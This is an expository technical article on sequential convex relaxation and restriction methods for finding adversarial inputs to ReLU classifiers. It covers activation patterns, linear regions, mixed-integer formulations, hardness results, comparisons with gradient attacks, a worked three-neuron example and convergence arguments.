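# Sequential convex relaxation for adversarial attacks on ReLU networks

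## Adversarial inputs and the regions on which a ReLU network is linear

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the usual example, a change to an image's pixel values too small for a person to notice makes a classifier mislabel the image. Sequential convex relaxation is a family of methods for finding such inputs when the model is a ReLU network, a neural network in which each neuron computes a number and outputs that number or zero, whichever is larger. The input space of a ReLU network divides into polyhedra (regions with flat walls), and on each polyhedron the network is an affine function (a matrix times the input, plus a constant). Finding the best adversarial input inside one polyhedron is therefore a convex optimisation problem of a kind that standard software solves reliably. The methods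 solve a series of these problems, each on a polyhedron near the previous solution.

The connection between adversarial inputs and linearity goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If a score is a weighted sum of n features and an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, moving every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. This increase grows with the number of features, so small changes to hundreds of pixels can add up to a large change in the score. In one of the paper's experiments, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after a change of 0.25 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument is exact for a linear model, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so there it holds only within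 the linear region that contains the input.

### The two attack problems

Let x be the original input, a list of d numbers, and let the network compute a score f_j(x) for every class j. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Three norms are in common use for the size of a perturbation δ:

‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δ_d|

A limit on the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm allows a small change to every pixel, while a limit on its ℓ1 norm caps the total change across all pixels, which the attacker may concentrate in a few.

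Write c for the correct class and t for a competing one. The margin is the difference of their scores:

m_t(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x)

When the margin is negative the network prefers t to c, and the attack has succeeded. A fixed-budget attack makes the margin as small as possible within a given distance ε of the original:

minimise m_t(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0,1]ᵈ

The condition x′ ∈ [0,1]ᵈ keeps pixel values in their valid range. A minimum-norm attack leaves the distance open and looks for the smallest change that is enough:

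minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to m_t(x′) ≤ 0 for some t ≠ c, and x′ ∈ [0,1]ᵈ

The constraint is "≤ 0" because the problem would have no minimiser with a strict inequality. The solution lies exactly on the boundary between two classes, and an arbitrarily small further change normally moves it into the other class. In both problems, the attacker can solve once for each competing class and keep the best result, which means nine runs for ten digits.

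Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a solver for the first problem can also solve the second by binary search on ε. The fixed-budget problem underlies robust accuracy, the most common summary of a classifier's robustness, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to size ε. Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every adversarial input the attack finds is valid but it may miss others.

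### One activation pattern, one affine map

A ReLU network computes its scores layer by layer. Start from h₀ = x. Layer k has a weight matrix Wₖ and a bias vector bₖ, and it computes

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ, hₖ = max(0, zₖ)

with the maximum taken entry by entry. The entries of zₖ are the pre-activations. The last layer has no ReLU, and its pre-activations are the class scores. Convolutions and average pooling fit the same scheme, because they are linear maps with a particular structure.

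Only the maximum is non-linear, and for a given input it does one of two things at each neuron. If the pre-activation is positive the neuron is on and passes the value unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The activation pattern lists these states for every ReLU in the network. Put the states of layer k on the diagonal of a matrix Dₖ, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and the maximum becomes a multiplication: hₖ = Dₖzₖ. For a network with two hidden layers, substitution then gives

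f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + W₃D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂) + b₃

which is affine in x as long as D₁ and D₂ stay the same. For any depth, Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, write the pre-activations of layer k as Vₖx + aₖ. The matrices follow from V₁ = W₁ and a₁ = b₁ by the rule

Vₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖVₖ, aₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Dₖaₖ + bₖ₊₁

A single forward pass through the network yields all of them at modest extra cost.

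The same matrices show where the formula is valid. It holds for every input that produces the same pattern, and each neuron contributes one linear inequality to that condition. For neuron i of layer k,

(Vₖx + aₖ)ᵢ ≥ 0 if the neuron is on, (Vₖx + aₖ)ᵢ ≤ 0 if it is off

A network with N hidden neurons thus gives N inequalities, and together they cut out a polyhedron, the linear region of that pattern.

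The running example in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is a network with one input, two hidden neurons and an output that always equals the input. Up to scaling, such a network is f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The first neuron is on only for positive x and the second only for negative x, so they are never both on. There are two regions, but f(x) = x on both, so crossing the boundary between regions need not change the affine function.

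At x = 0, both pre-activations in this example are zero. A pre-activation of exactly zero is a tie, and the input then belongs to more than one closed region. The affine maps of those regions agree at that point because the network is continuous. Croce and Hein ignore ties because they form a set of measure zero. This is reasonable for inputs drawn at random, but less so for inputs found by an optimiser, because, as Croce and Hein also observe, the best adversarial input within a region typically lies on one of its walls.

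Finding that input means solving a linear or quadratic program. A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. A quadratic program has the same kind of constraints but a quadratic objective, such as a squared distance, which here is always convex. In both cases every local minimum is global, and solvers can find one in polynomial time.

On a fixed region Q, the network is an affine map f(x) = Vx + a. Let V_c and V_t be the rows of V that belong to the two classes. The margin is then (V_c − V_t)x′ + a_c − a_t, which is linear in x′, so both attack problems become convex when x′ is restricted to Q. These restricted problems are called region programs. The minimum-norm version is a linear program for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and a quadratic program for ℓ2. The ℓ∞ program minimises one extra variable s, subject to −s ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ s for every pixel j. The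 fixed-budget version is also a linear program for ℓ1 and ℓ∞. With an ℓ2 budget, the quadratic term moves into a constraint and the problem stays convex. A minimum-norm region program can have no solution if the boundary between the classes does not pass through Q.

### How many patterns occur

One could in principle solve the region program for every pattern and keep the best answer. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, but geometry rules most of them out when the input has few dimensions. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches state along a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most

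C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

pieces, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n.

*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz et al., 2025) illustrates this with three neurons on a plane. Their pre-activations are 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 0.6, −0.9x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 4.8 and 3x₂ − 5. Three lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, one fewer than the eight possible on/off patterns. The missing pattern has all three neurons off. The third neuron is off only if x₂ is at most 5/3. In that case, the first is off only if x₁ is below about 1.12 and the second only if x₁ is above about 4.03, so they can't both be off.

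The gap between the numbers of regions and activation patterns widens quickly as neurons are added. For 20 neurons and a two-dimensional input, Seck, Loosli and Canu (2021), in *Linear Program Powered Attack*, count 211 regions (1 + 20 + 190), about 0.02% of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns. With 30 neurons, there are 466 regions and roughly a billion patterns.

A second-layer neuron receives the first layer's output, so its switching surface bends wherever it crosses a first-layer neuron's switching surface. Huchette and colleagues describe a construction in which each layer of four neurons folds the interval [0,1] into four segments. Ten such layers give 4¹⁰ linear pieces, over a million, from 40 neurons and a single input. This is still only about one in a million of the 2⁴⁰ activation patterns. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n neurons per hidden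 layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound to estimate the running time of brute-force enumeration.

The number of patterns can still be very large for images, because the sum of binomials equals 2ⁿ when the input has at least as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so a layer of 100 neurons can in principle realise all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns somewhere in the input space. In practice, an attacker has fewer patterns to consider, because only a small neighbourhood of x matters and many neurons cannot change state anywhere in it.

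### The exact formulation

A mixed-integer program (MIP) handles all the patterns at once. It is a linear or quadratic program in which some variables must be whole numbers, here one yes/no variable for each ReLU whose state is open. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation z lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0 for every allowed input. Tjeng and colleagues describe its output h with a binary variable q and four inequalities:

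h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·q, h ≤ z − l(1 − q), q ∈ {0, 1}

If q = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If q = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. These are called "big-M" constraints because M traditionally denotes the large constants (here u and −l) that ensure an inequality has no effect when it should not apply. Combining these constraints with the linear equations between layers and one of the two attack problems gives an exact formulation, meaning that its optimum is the true optimum of the attack.

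A neuron with u ≤ 0 or l ≥ 0 is stable: its state is the same for all allowed inputs, so it needs no binary variable. Tighter bounds can show that more neurons are stable, which makes the problem much faster to solve. On one convolutional MNIST classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the solver of Tjeng and colleagues took 3.5 seconds per image on average with bounds computed over the neighbourhood of x, and 58 seconds with bounds computed over all valid images. It handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs and gave the first exact robust accuracy for an MNIST classifier at that budget. It found adversarial inputs for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for the rest.

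Those sizes are from 2017 and depend heavily on how many neurons are stable. Seck and colleagues noted in 2021 that exact methods can run for hours on a single example without reaching an answer. In their 2025 survey, Huchette and colleagues still find that standard solvers often do not scale to large networks.

There are two ways to make the mixed-integer program convex. One is to fix every binary variable to its value at some known input. The result is equivalent to the region program for that input's pattern, as Seck and colleagues explain. This is a convex restriction, which replaces a non-convex feasible set with a convex subset. Every solution is a real input with the scores that the network computes for it, but better solutions may lie outside the subset.

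The other way is to let each q take any value between 0 and 1. This is a convex relaxation, which replaces the feasible set by a convex superset. Eliminating q leaves h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

so that the permitted pairs (z, h) fill a triangle instead of following the bent line of the ReLU. With l = −1 and u = 3, a neuron whose pre-activation is 0 may output anything up to 0.75 in the relaxed problem, although the real output is 0. The scores in the solution may therefore belong to no real input. In a fixed-budget attack the relaxed optimum is a lower bound on the true minimum margin, and a positive bound for every competing class proves that no adversarial input exists within the budget. A restriction gives an upper bound, together with an input that attains it. The name "sequential convex relaxation" is loose in this respect, since most of the programs in question are restrictions.

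### Why the pattern is the hard part

Verifying a ReLU network means determining whether some input satisfies given linear conditions while its output satisfies others. An example is determining whether there is an adversarial input for class t within a given ℓ∞ budget. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but an efficient general method for finding one could also be used to solve every other problem in NP efficiently.

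Their proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses with three terms each, into a network. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is, so a few neurons can check a clause. But network inputs are real numbers, so the proof also has to force each one near 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues did this by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. However, this expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so their condition allows that input too.

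Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their repair of the other half, which shows that solutions are easy to check, is more useful here. Katz and colleagues had proposed checking the input itself, but didn't show that a short enough input always exists. Sälzer and Lange check the activation pattern instead. Given the pattern, linear programming solves the rest in polynomial time. The only hard step is choosing the pattern, which region-based attacks do heuristically.

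Later results rule out most of the hoped-for exceptions. Froese and colleagues proved that going through all linear regions is essentially the best possible general method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. For a fixed number of layers, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to the input dimension. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves NP-completeness even for networks with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. The problem is solvable in polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and its complexity remains open for widths two and three.

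Approximating the answer is also hard in general. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the minimum ℓ1 perturbation to within a factor of about ln n for a network with n neurons. These are all worst-case results, and they leave open how often a heuristic succeeds on the networks that people train in practice.

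### Gradient-based attacks

The most widely used heuristics follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the network's output fastest. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x)), where J is the training loss. This step uses the whole ℓ∞ budget and is the optimal attack on logistic regression.

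Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind. Whenever a step leaves the allowed neighbourhood, PGD moves the point back to the nearest point inside it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made PGD the basis of adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), turns the minimum-norm problem into an unconstrained one by minimising ‖δ‖₂² plus a constant times a penalty. The penalty is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, and it stops falling once the target leads by a chosen amount.

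*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The method is fast, but it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes.

In 2021 Seck and colleagues counted PGD and Carlini–Wagner among the strongest attacks but noted that both sometimes miss existing adversarial inputs. DeepFool is the attack most similar to the region-based methods. On a ReLU network, its linear approximation is exactly the affine map of the current region, so its first step solves the ℓ2 minimum-norm region program without the region's boundary constraints or the limits on pixel values. That step can end in a region with a different affine map, where the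 label may not change as predicted. A region program keeps the boundary constraints, so the margin it computes is the network's actual margin at the solution.

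## The sequential procedure worked through on a three-neuron network

A region program finds the best input in one linear region, but the network may still classify that input correctly. Since the solution typically lies on the region's boundary, there may be a better input just across it. The sequential procedure therefore records an activation pattern at the solution and solves the region program for that pattern. It repeats these steps until it finds an adversarial input or stops making progress.

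### The steps in both versions

In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker chooses a competing class t and a budget ε, and sets x⁰ = x, the original input. Round k then has five steps, starting with k = 0:

1. Run the current input xᵏ through the network and note every pre-activation.
2. Record the activation pattern. A neuron counts as on if its pre-activation is positive or zero, and as off if it is negative.
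3. Write the region program for this pattern. For each neuron that is on, replace the ReLU with h = z and add the constraint z ≥ 0. For each neuron that is off, use h = 0 and z ≤ 0. Add the budget and the limits on pixel values, and minimise the margin.
4. Solve the program and call the solution xᵏ⁺¹.
5. Run xᵏ⁺¹ through the network to get its actual margin and its pattern. If the margin is negative, the attack has succeeded. If the pattern is the one from step 2, stop. Otherwise go back to step 3 with the new pattern.

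The next program depends on the current input only through the input's pattern, so a repeated pattern would lead to the same program again. An attacker who wants the lowest margin the procedure can reach, not just a negative one, continues after the first success until the pattern repeats.

Seck and colleagues write the program in the layered form of step 3, with the pre-activations and outputs as variables alongside the input, so they don't need to compute the region's affine map. Croce and Hein compute the map and keep only the input as a variable.

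The forward pass in step 5 is needed even though the program already contains the network's exact formula for the region, because numerical solvers satisfy constraints only up to a small tolerance. A pre-activation that should be exactly zero can therefore come out as −10⁻⁹, and the neuron would then count as off under the rule in step 2. To avoid this, an implementation needs its own tolerance for deciding what counts as zero.

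Whether a neuron with a pre-activation of zero counts as on or off is a convention. Step 2 follows Seck and colleagues in counting it as on, while Croce and Hein's formula for the affine map counts it as off. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, allow either state, and *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) calls the activation patterns that fit a given point "compatible" with it.

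The minimum-norm version differs mainly in step 3. The program minimises ‖x′ − x‖, the distance from the original input x and not from the current iterate, and the condition m_t(x′) ≤ 0 replaces the budget. The attacker keeps the closest adversarial input found so far. This version needs a starting point whose region contains an input with a margin of zero or less. An input that the network already misclassifies is a safe choice.

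As in any region program, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms give linear programs, and the ℓ2 norm gives a quadratic objective or constraint. The ℓ1 norm needs one extra variable uⱼ per pixel, with −uⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ uⱼ, so that uⱼ is at least the size of the change to that pixel. The fixed-budget version limits the sum of these variables, and the minimum-norm version minimises it. Encoding the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms with auxiliary variables is standard, and *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also mentions it for the different task of correcting a network's weights.

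### The example network

The network has two inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons, and two classes. The pre-activations are

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5

z₂ = x₁ − 0.5

z₃ = x₂ − 0.5

With hᵢ = max(0, zᵢ), let the scores be f_c = 2 + 3h₂ for the correct class and f_t = h₁ + h₃ for the other. The margin is their difference:

m(x) = 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 0.5) + 3·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) − max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

The original input is (0, 0), and the attacker may set each coordinate to any value between −1 and 1. This is a fixed-budget attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.

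At (0, 0) the pre-activations are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the pattern is (on, off, off). The scores are 2 and 0.5, and the margin is 1.5. With neurons 2 and 3 off, the margin reduces to 2 − (x₁ + x₂ + 0.5), and the region program is

minimise 1.5 − x₁ − x₂

subject to

x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0 (neuron 1 stays on)

x₁ − 0.5 ≤ 0 (neuron 2 stays off)

x₂ − 0.5 ≤ 0 (neuron 3 stays off)

−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1

−1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

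Increasing either coordinate lowers the margin, so both rise until neurons 2 and 3 are about to switch on. The solution is (0.5, 0.5), with a margin of 0.5. A forward pass confirms this, giving pre-activations of 1.5, 0 and 0 and scores of 2 and 1.5. The attack has removed two thirds of the margin, but the network still predicts the correct class.

Neurons 2 and 3 are now both tied, so four patterns are compatible with the point. Step 2 counts both ties as on and records (on, on, on). (Counting them as off would give the old pattern again, and the procedure would stop here without success.) With all three neurons on, the margin is

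2 − (x₁ + x₂ + 0.5) + 3(x₁ − 0.5) − (x₂ − 0.5) = 0.5 + 2x₁ − 2x₂

and the next program is

minimise 0.5 + 2x₁ − 2x₂

subject to

x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0 (neuron 1 stays on)

x₁ − 0.5 ≥ 0 (neuron 2 stays on)

x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0 (neuron 3 stays on)

−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1

−1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

The coefficient of x₁ has changed sign. Neuron 2 adds three times its output to the score of the correct class, so increasing x₁ beyond 0.5 now raises the margin. The solver leaves x₁ at 0.5, the smallest value the constraints allow, and raises x₂ to 1. At (0.5, 1) the pre-activations are 2, 0 and 0.5, the scores are 2 and 2.5, and the margin is −0.5. The network now predicts the wrong class, so the attack has succeeded after two linear programs.

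Neuron 2 is still tied at this point and counts as on, so the pattern is again (on, on, on) and the procedure stops. The margin here, −0.5, is the global minimum over the box. Increasing x₂ never raises the margin, so some minimiser has x₂ = 1. Along that edge the margin is −x₁ + 3·max(0, x₁ − 0.5), which falls until x₁ = 0.5 and rises afterwards.

One can also check every region. The three switching lines cut the plane into seven regions. Five cover some area of the box, and the other two each touch it at only one point, where the margin is 2.

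| Pattern | Margin on the region | Lowest margin in the box | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | 2 | 2 | everywhere in the region |
| on, off, off | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| on, on, off | 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| on, off, on | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ | −0.5 | (0.5, 1) |
| on, on, on | 0.5 + 2x₁ − 2x₂ | −0.5 | (0.5, 1) |

The procedure solved programs for only two of these patterns. Of the four patterns compatible with (0.5, 0.5), only the two with neuron 3 on lead to the global minimum.

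### The minimum-norm version on the same network

Suppose the attacker now wants the smallest ℓ∞ change that removes the margin, and treats the limits of −1 and 1 as the valid range of the inputs. The program for the pattern at (0, 0) has no solution. The constraint 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 requires the coordinates to add up to at least 1.5, but keeping neurons 2 and 3 off limits each coordinate to at most 0.5, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

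The adversarial input (0.5, 1) is a better place to start. For its pattern, (on, on, on), the program is

minimise s

subject to

−s ≤ x₁ ≤ s

−s ≤ x₂ ≤ s

0.5 + 2x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 0 (the margin is at most zero)

together with the same sign constraints and limits as before. The margin condition says that x₂ must exceed x₁ by at least 0.25. As x₁ is at least 0.5, x₂ must be at least 0.75, and the solution is (0.5, 0.75) with s = 0.75. This is also the smallest ℓ∞ change over the whole box. The only other region that contains adversarial inputs is (on, off, on), where 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ stays positive as long as x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ is below 0.75.

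The two scores are equal at (0.5, 0.75). To make sure the label changes, the attacker can require a margin of, say, −0.1 or less. The solution then moves to (0.5, 0.8), and the distance grows to 0.8.

With the ℓ2 norm, the program for (on, on, on) is quadratic, with objective x₁² + x₂². Its solution is again (0.5, 0.75), at a distance of about 0.901. The neighbouring region (on, off, on) contains a slightly closer input, (0.4, 0.8), at a distance of about 0.894. The difference is larger with the ℓ1 norm, where the best input in (on, on, on) has norm 1.25 and (0, 1) in the neighbouring region has norm 1. The procedure misses both closer inputs because it counts the tie at neuron 2 as on.

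### A sequence of restrictions

With the sign constraints in place, every program in the sequence is a restriction, despite the name "sequential convex relaxation". A ReLU's output h satisfies three conditions, which *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) uses as its starting point:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h(h − z) = 0

The product h(h − z) makes the problem non-convex. It is zero if either factor is zero, and an activation pattern specifies which one is zero for each neuron, h − z if the neuron is on and h if it is off. Choosing the factor in advance makes the conditions linear but excludes every input that needs the other choice. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) calls this a convex restriction and describes it as, in a sense, the opposite of a convex relaxation.

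A relaxation allows both possibilities by weakening the product condition. In the example, the triangle relaxation from the previous section bounds h₁ above by 0.625(x₁ + x₂ + 2) and h₃ by 0.25(x₂ + 1). Minimising the relaxed margin over the box gives −0.6875, again at (0.5, 1). The network doesn't produce this margin at any input in the box. At (0.5, 1), h₁ is 2.1875 in the relaxed solution but 2 in the network. The relaxation does prove that no input in the box has a margin below −0.6875. The two region programs gave 0.5 and −0.5, which are margins the network does produce.

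Researchers who verify networks still call a relaxation tight to the extent that its optimum approaches the true optimum of the non-convex problem, as in *(DNN)²* (2026). In this example, the triangle relaxation's minimum is 0.1875 below the true minimum. For a restriction, the corresponding measure is how far its minimum is above the true one. The program for (on, off, off) was 1 too high, and the one for (on, on, on) was exact.

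"Sequential convex restriction" would be a more accurate name, and engineers already use it for a problem in power grids. In *Feasible Path Identification in Optimal Power Flow with Sequential Convex Restriction*, Lee, Turitsyn and colleagues (2019) look for a way to move a grid from one operating state to another without violating any limit on the way. In each round, they construct a convex set of permissible states around the current one and optimise within it. Because the set is convex, the straight line to the new state stays inside it, so the whole path is safe.

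Region programs have the same property. Every point on the path from (0, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1) lies in a region whose formula the procedure has used. The margin falls steadily from 1.5 to −0.5 along this path and reaches zero at (0.5, 0.75), the solution of the ℓ∞ minimum-norm problem.

### Where the words come from

Sequential convex programming is a general approach to non-convex optimisation. As Boyd describes it in the lecture slides *Sequential Convex Programming*, each iteration replaces the non-convex functions with convex approximations over a convex "trust region" around the current estimate, solves the resulting problem, and takes its solution as the next estimate. Boyd calls this a heuristic because it can miss the optimum or even fail to find a feasible point, and the result often depends on the starting point.

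The approximations are poor if the trust region is too large, and progress is slow if it is too small. Boyd adjusts its size by comparing the actual improvement with the predicted one. With his typical settings, if a step achieves at least a tenth of the predicted improvement, he accepts it and enlarges the trust region by 10%. Otherwise, he keeps the current estimate and halves the region.

In the attack, the linear region replaces the trust region. The affine approximation is exact there, so the predicted and actual improvements always agree and the attacker doesn't need to adjust the region's size. However, the attacker can't choose that size, and a small region allows only a small step.

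An attacker can also use the old pattern in two other ways. The first is to drop the sign constraints and apply the affine map over the whole budget. In the example, this step goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the predicted margin is −0.5 but the actual margin is 0.5. The second is to optimise over a convex relaxation of the network and use the pattern only in a penalty on neurons whose outputs differ from what a ReLU would give. Solving this second kind of program repeatedly would be a sequential convex relaxation in the literal sense.

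The phrase "sequential convex relaxation" also has an established use in control theory. *Sequential Convex Relaxation for Convex Optimization with Bilinear Matrix Equalities* (2016) rewrites a constraint containing products of unknown matrices as a limit on the rank of a larger matrix. It relaxes that limit with the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The algorithm repeatedly lowers the sum of the objective and a measure of how badly the solution violates the original equation. The paper demonstrates the algorithm by designing a controller. *SequentialConvexRelaxation.jl*, a package for the Julia programming language, offers a method of this kind and also supports variables that must be 0 or 1.

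The ReLU condition h(h − z) = 0 also contains a product of unknowns, so the two subjects are mathematically related. But the region-based attacks have other names. Croce and Hein call theirs rLR-QP, and Seck and colleagues call theirs LiPPA. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) uses similar terms for a framework based on perturbation analysis that yields variants of several earlier attacks.

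### An attack by sequential quadratic programming

SQUAT, which Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022) presented in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, is close to the sequential procedure in both name and method. It looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that makes the target class's score at least as high as every other score. At each iterate xₖ it replaces the scores with their first-order approximations and solves a quadratic program for a step d:

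minimise ½‖xₖ + d − x‖² subject to the linearised class constraints

SQUAT then moves by αd, for a fixed α. On a ReLU network, this amounts to solving the minimum-norm region program without its sign constraints, as in DeepFool's first step, so a single step can cross many regions. On the three-neuron network, the linearisation at (0, 0) places the class boundary on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. The nearest point on that line is (0.75, 0.75), where the linearisation predicts a margin of zero but the actual margin is 0.5. SQUAT would not start at (0, 0), because Beuzeville and colleagues found that an arbitrary image of the target class is a better starting point than the original input.

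After about 2,000 such steps, SQUAT switches to programs that also include the second derivatives of the scores, and moves by 0.15 times the solution. Computing the second derivatives for one image takes roughly one forward and one backward pass per pixel, so the 20 or so steps of this phase require nearly 16,000 passes in each direction. For the raw scores of a ReLU network, this extra computation doesn't change the program, because the second derivatives are zero inside every linear region. They can matter only if the classifier's output includes a curved function, such as the softmax that converts scores into probabilities.

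Beuzeville and colleagues tested SQUAT on the first 500 MNIST test images, using a small convolutional network trained in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training with the DDN defence, and adversarial training with the TRADES defence. They compared SQUAT with the Carlini–Wagner attack and three others, DDN, FAB and ALMA. The DDN attack, which shares its name with the defence, repeatedly projects onto an ℓ2 ball around the original image. FAB combines projections with linear approximations of the network, and ALMA adapts the weight of its penalty as it runs. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance of the adversarial inputs from the original images, where lower is better for the attacker.

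| Attack | Ordinary training | DDN training | TRADES training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAT | 1.22 | 2.53 | 1.55 |
| ALMA | 1.24 | 2.48 | 1.44 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.28 | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| FAB | 1.29 | 2.61 | 1.63 |
| DDN | 1.31 | 2.55 | 1.80 |

SQUAT did slightly better than ALMA on the ordinary network, but ALMA did better on both robust ones. ALMA also needed much less computation. On the TRADES network it used about 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes per image, compared with 18,000 and 36,000 for SQUAT.

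Results on the TRADES network were sensitive to the step size α. In short trial runs without the second phase, the median distance was 1.68 with α = 0.4 and 2.01 with α = 0.5. Without region constraints, only α limits how far each step relies on the linear approximation, and Beuzeville and colleagues had to tune it separately for different networks.

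## When the iterates stay feasible and where they stop

When its region programs include sign constraints, the sequential procedure never worsens the objective from one program to the next and stops after finitely many programs, though it may stop without finding an adversarial input. The proofs assume exact arithmetic and a solver that returns a true minimiser of each program.

### The program's margin is the network's margin

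Let x′ be any input that satisfies the sign constraints of a region program. The first layer's pre-activations don't depend on the activation pattern, so they are the same in the program and the network. If the pattern marks a neuron as on, the constraint z ≥ 0 gives max(0, z) = z, and if it marks the neuron as off, z ≤ 0 gives max(0, z) = 0. Both match the program's outputs, so the second layer's pre-activations are also the same, and the argument repeats up to the class scores. Every solution is therefore a real input with the same margin in the program and the network.

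Conversely, suppose a pattern is compatible with x′, meaning that the network's pre-activations at x′ are at least zero for the neurons that are on in the pattern and at most zero for the others. Then x′ satisfies the sign constraints produced by the pattern's affine map. *Deep ReLU Programming* proves both directions. Pre-activations of exactly zero don't affect the result, because a neuron with a pre-activation of zero outputs zero whether it is on or off.

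### The objective never gets worse

Suppose each new activation pattern is compatible with the latest solution, xᵏ⁺¹. Then xᵏ⁺¹ satisfies the next program's sign constraints. The budget and pixel limits are the same in every round, so xᵏ⁺¹ is feasible for the next program, and that program's minimum can't be higher than the margin at xᵏ⁺¹. In a fixed-budget attack, the original input is feasible for the first program, so every program in the sequence has a solution.

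In a minimum-norm attack, xᵏ⁺¹ must also have a margin of at most zero. It meets this condition because the previous program imposed it on the network's actual margin. Once one program has a solution, all later ones do, and the distance from the original input never increases.

Without the sign constraints, none of this holds. On the three-neuron network, the unconstrained step from (0, 0) leads to (1, 1), where the margin is 0.5 and all three neurons are on. The affine margin for this pattern, 0.5 + 2x₁ − 2x₂, is smallest over the box at (−1, 1). The predicted margin there is −3.5, but the actual margin is 1 because neuron 2 is now off. The affine margin becomes 2 − x₁ − 2x₂, which is smallest over the box at (1, 1), so the iterates alternate between these two corners forever and never reach an adversarial input.

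Statisticians ran into the same problem with censored regression. Its loss is a sum of terms |yᵢ − max(0, ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)|, so it is a ReLU network in the parameters θ. *Deep ReLU Programming* describes an algorithm by Buchinsky that fits a model to the observations it currently treats as uncensored, checks which ones are uncensored under the new fit, and repeats. Fitzenberger showed that the algorithm doesn't always converge and may not end at a local minimum.

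### Why the procedure stops

For a given attack, the optimal value of a region program depends only on the pattern. If the attacker continues only when the new value is strictly lower than the last one, no value can repeat, so no pattern can repeat either. A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the procedure must stop.

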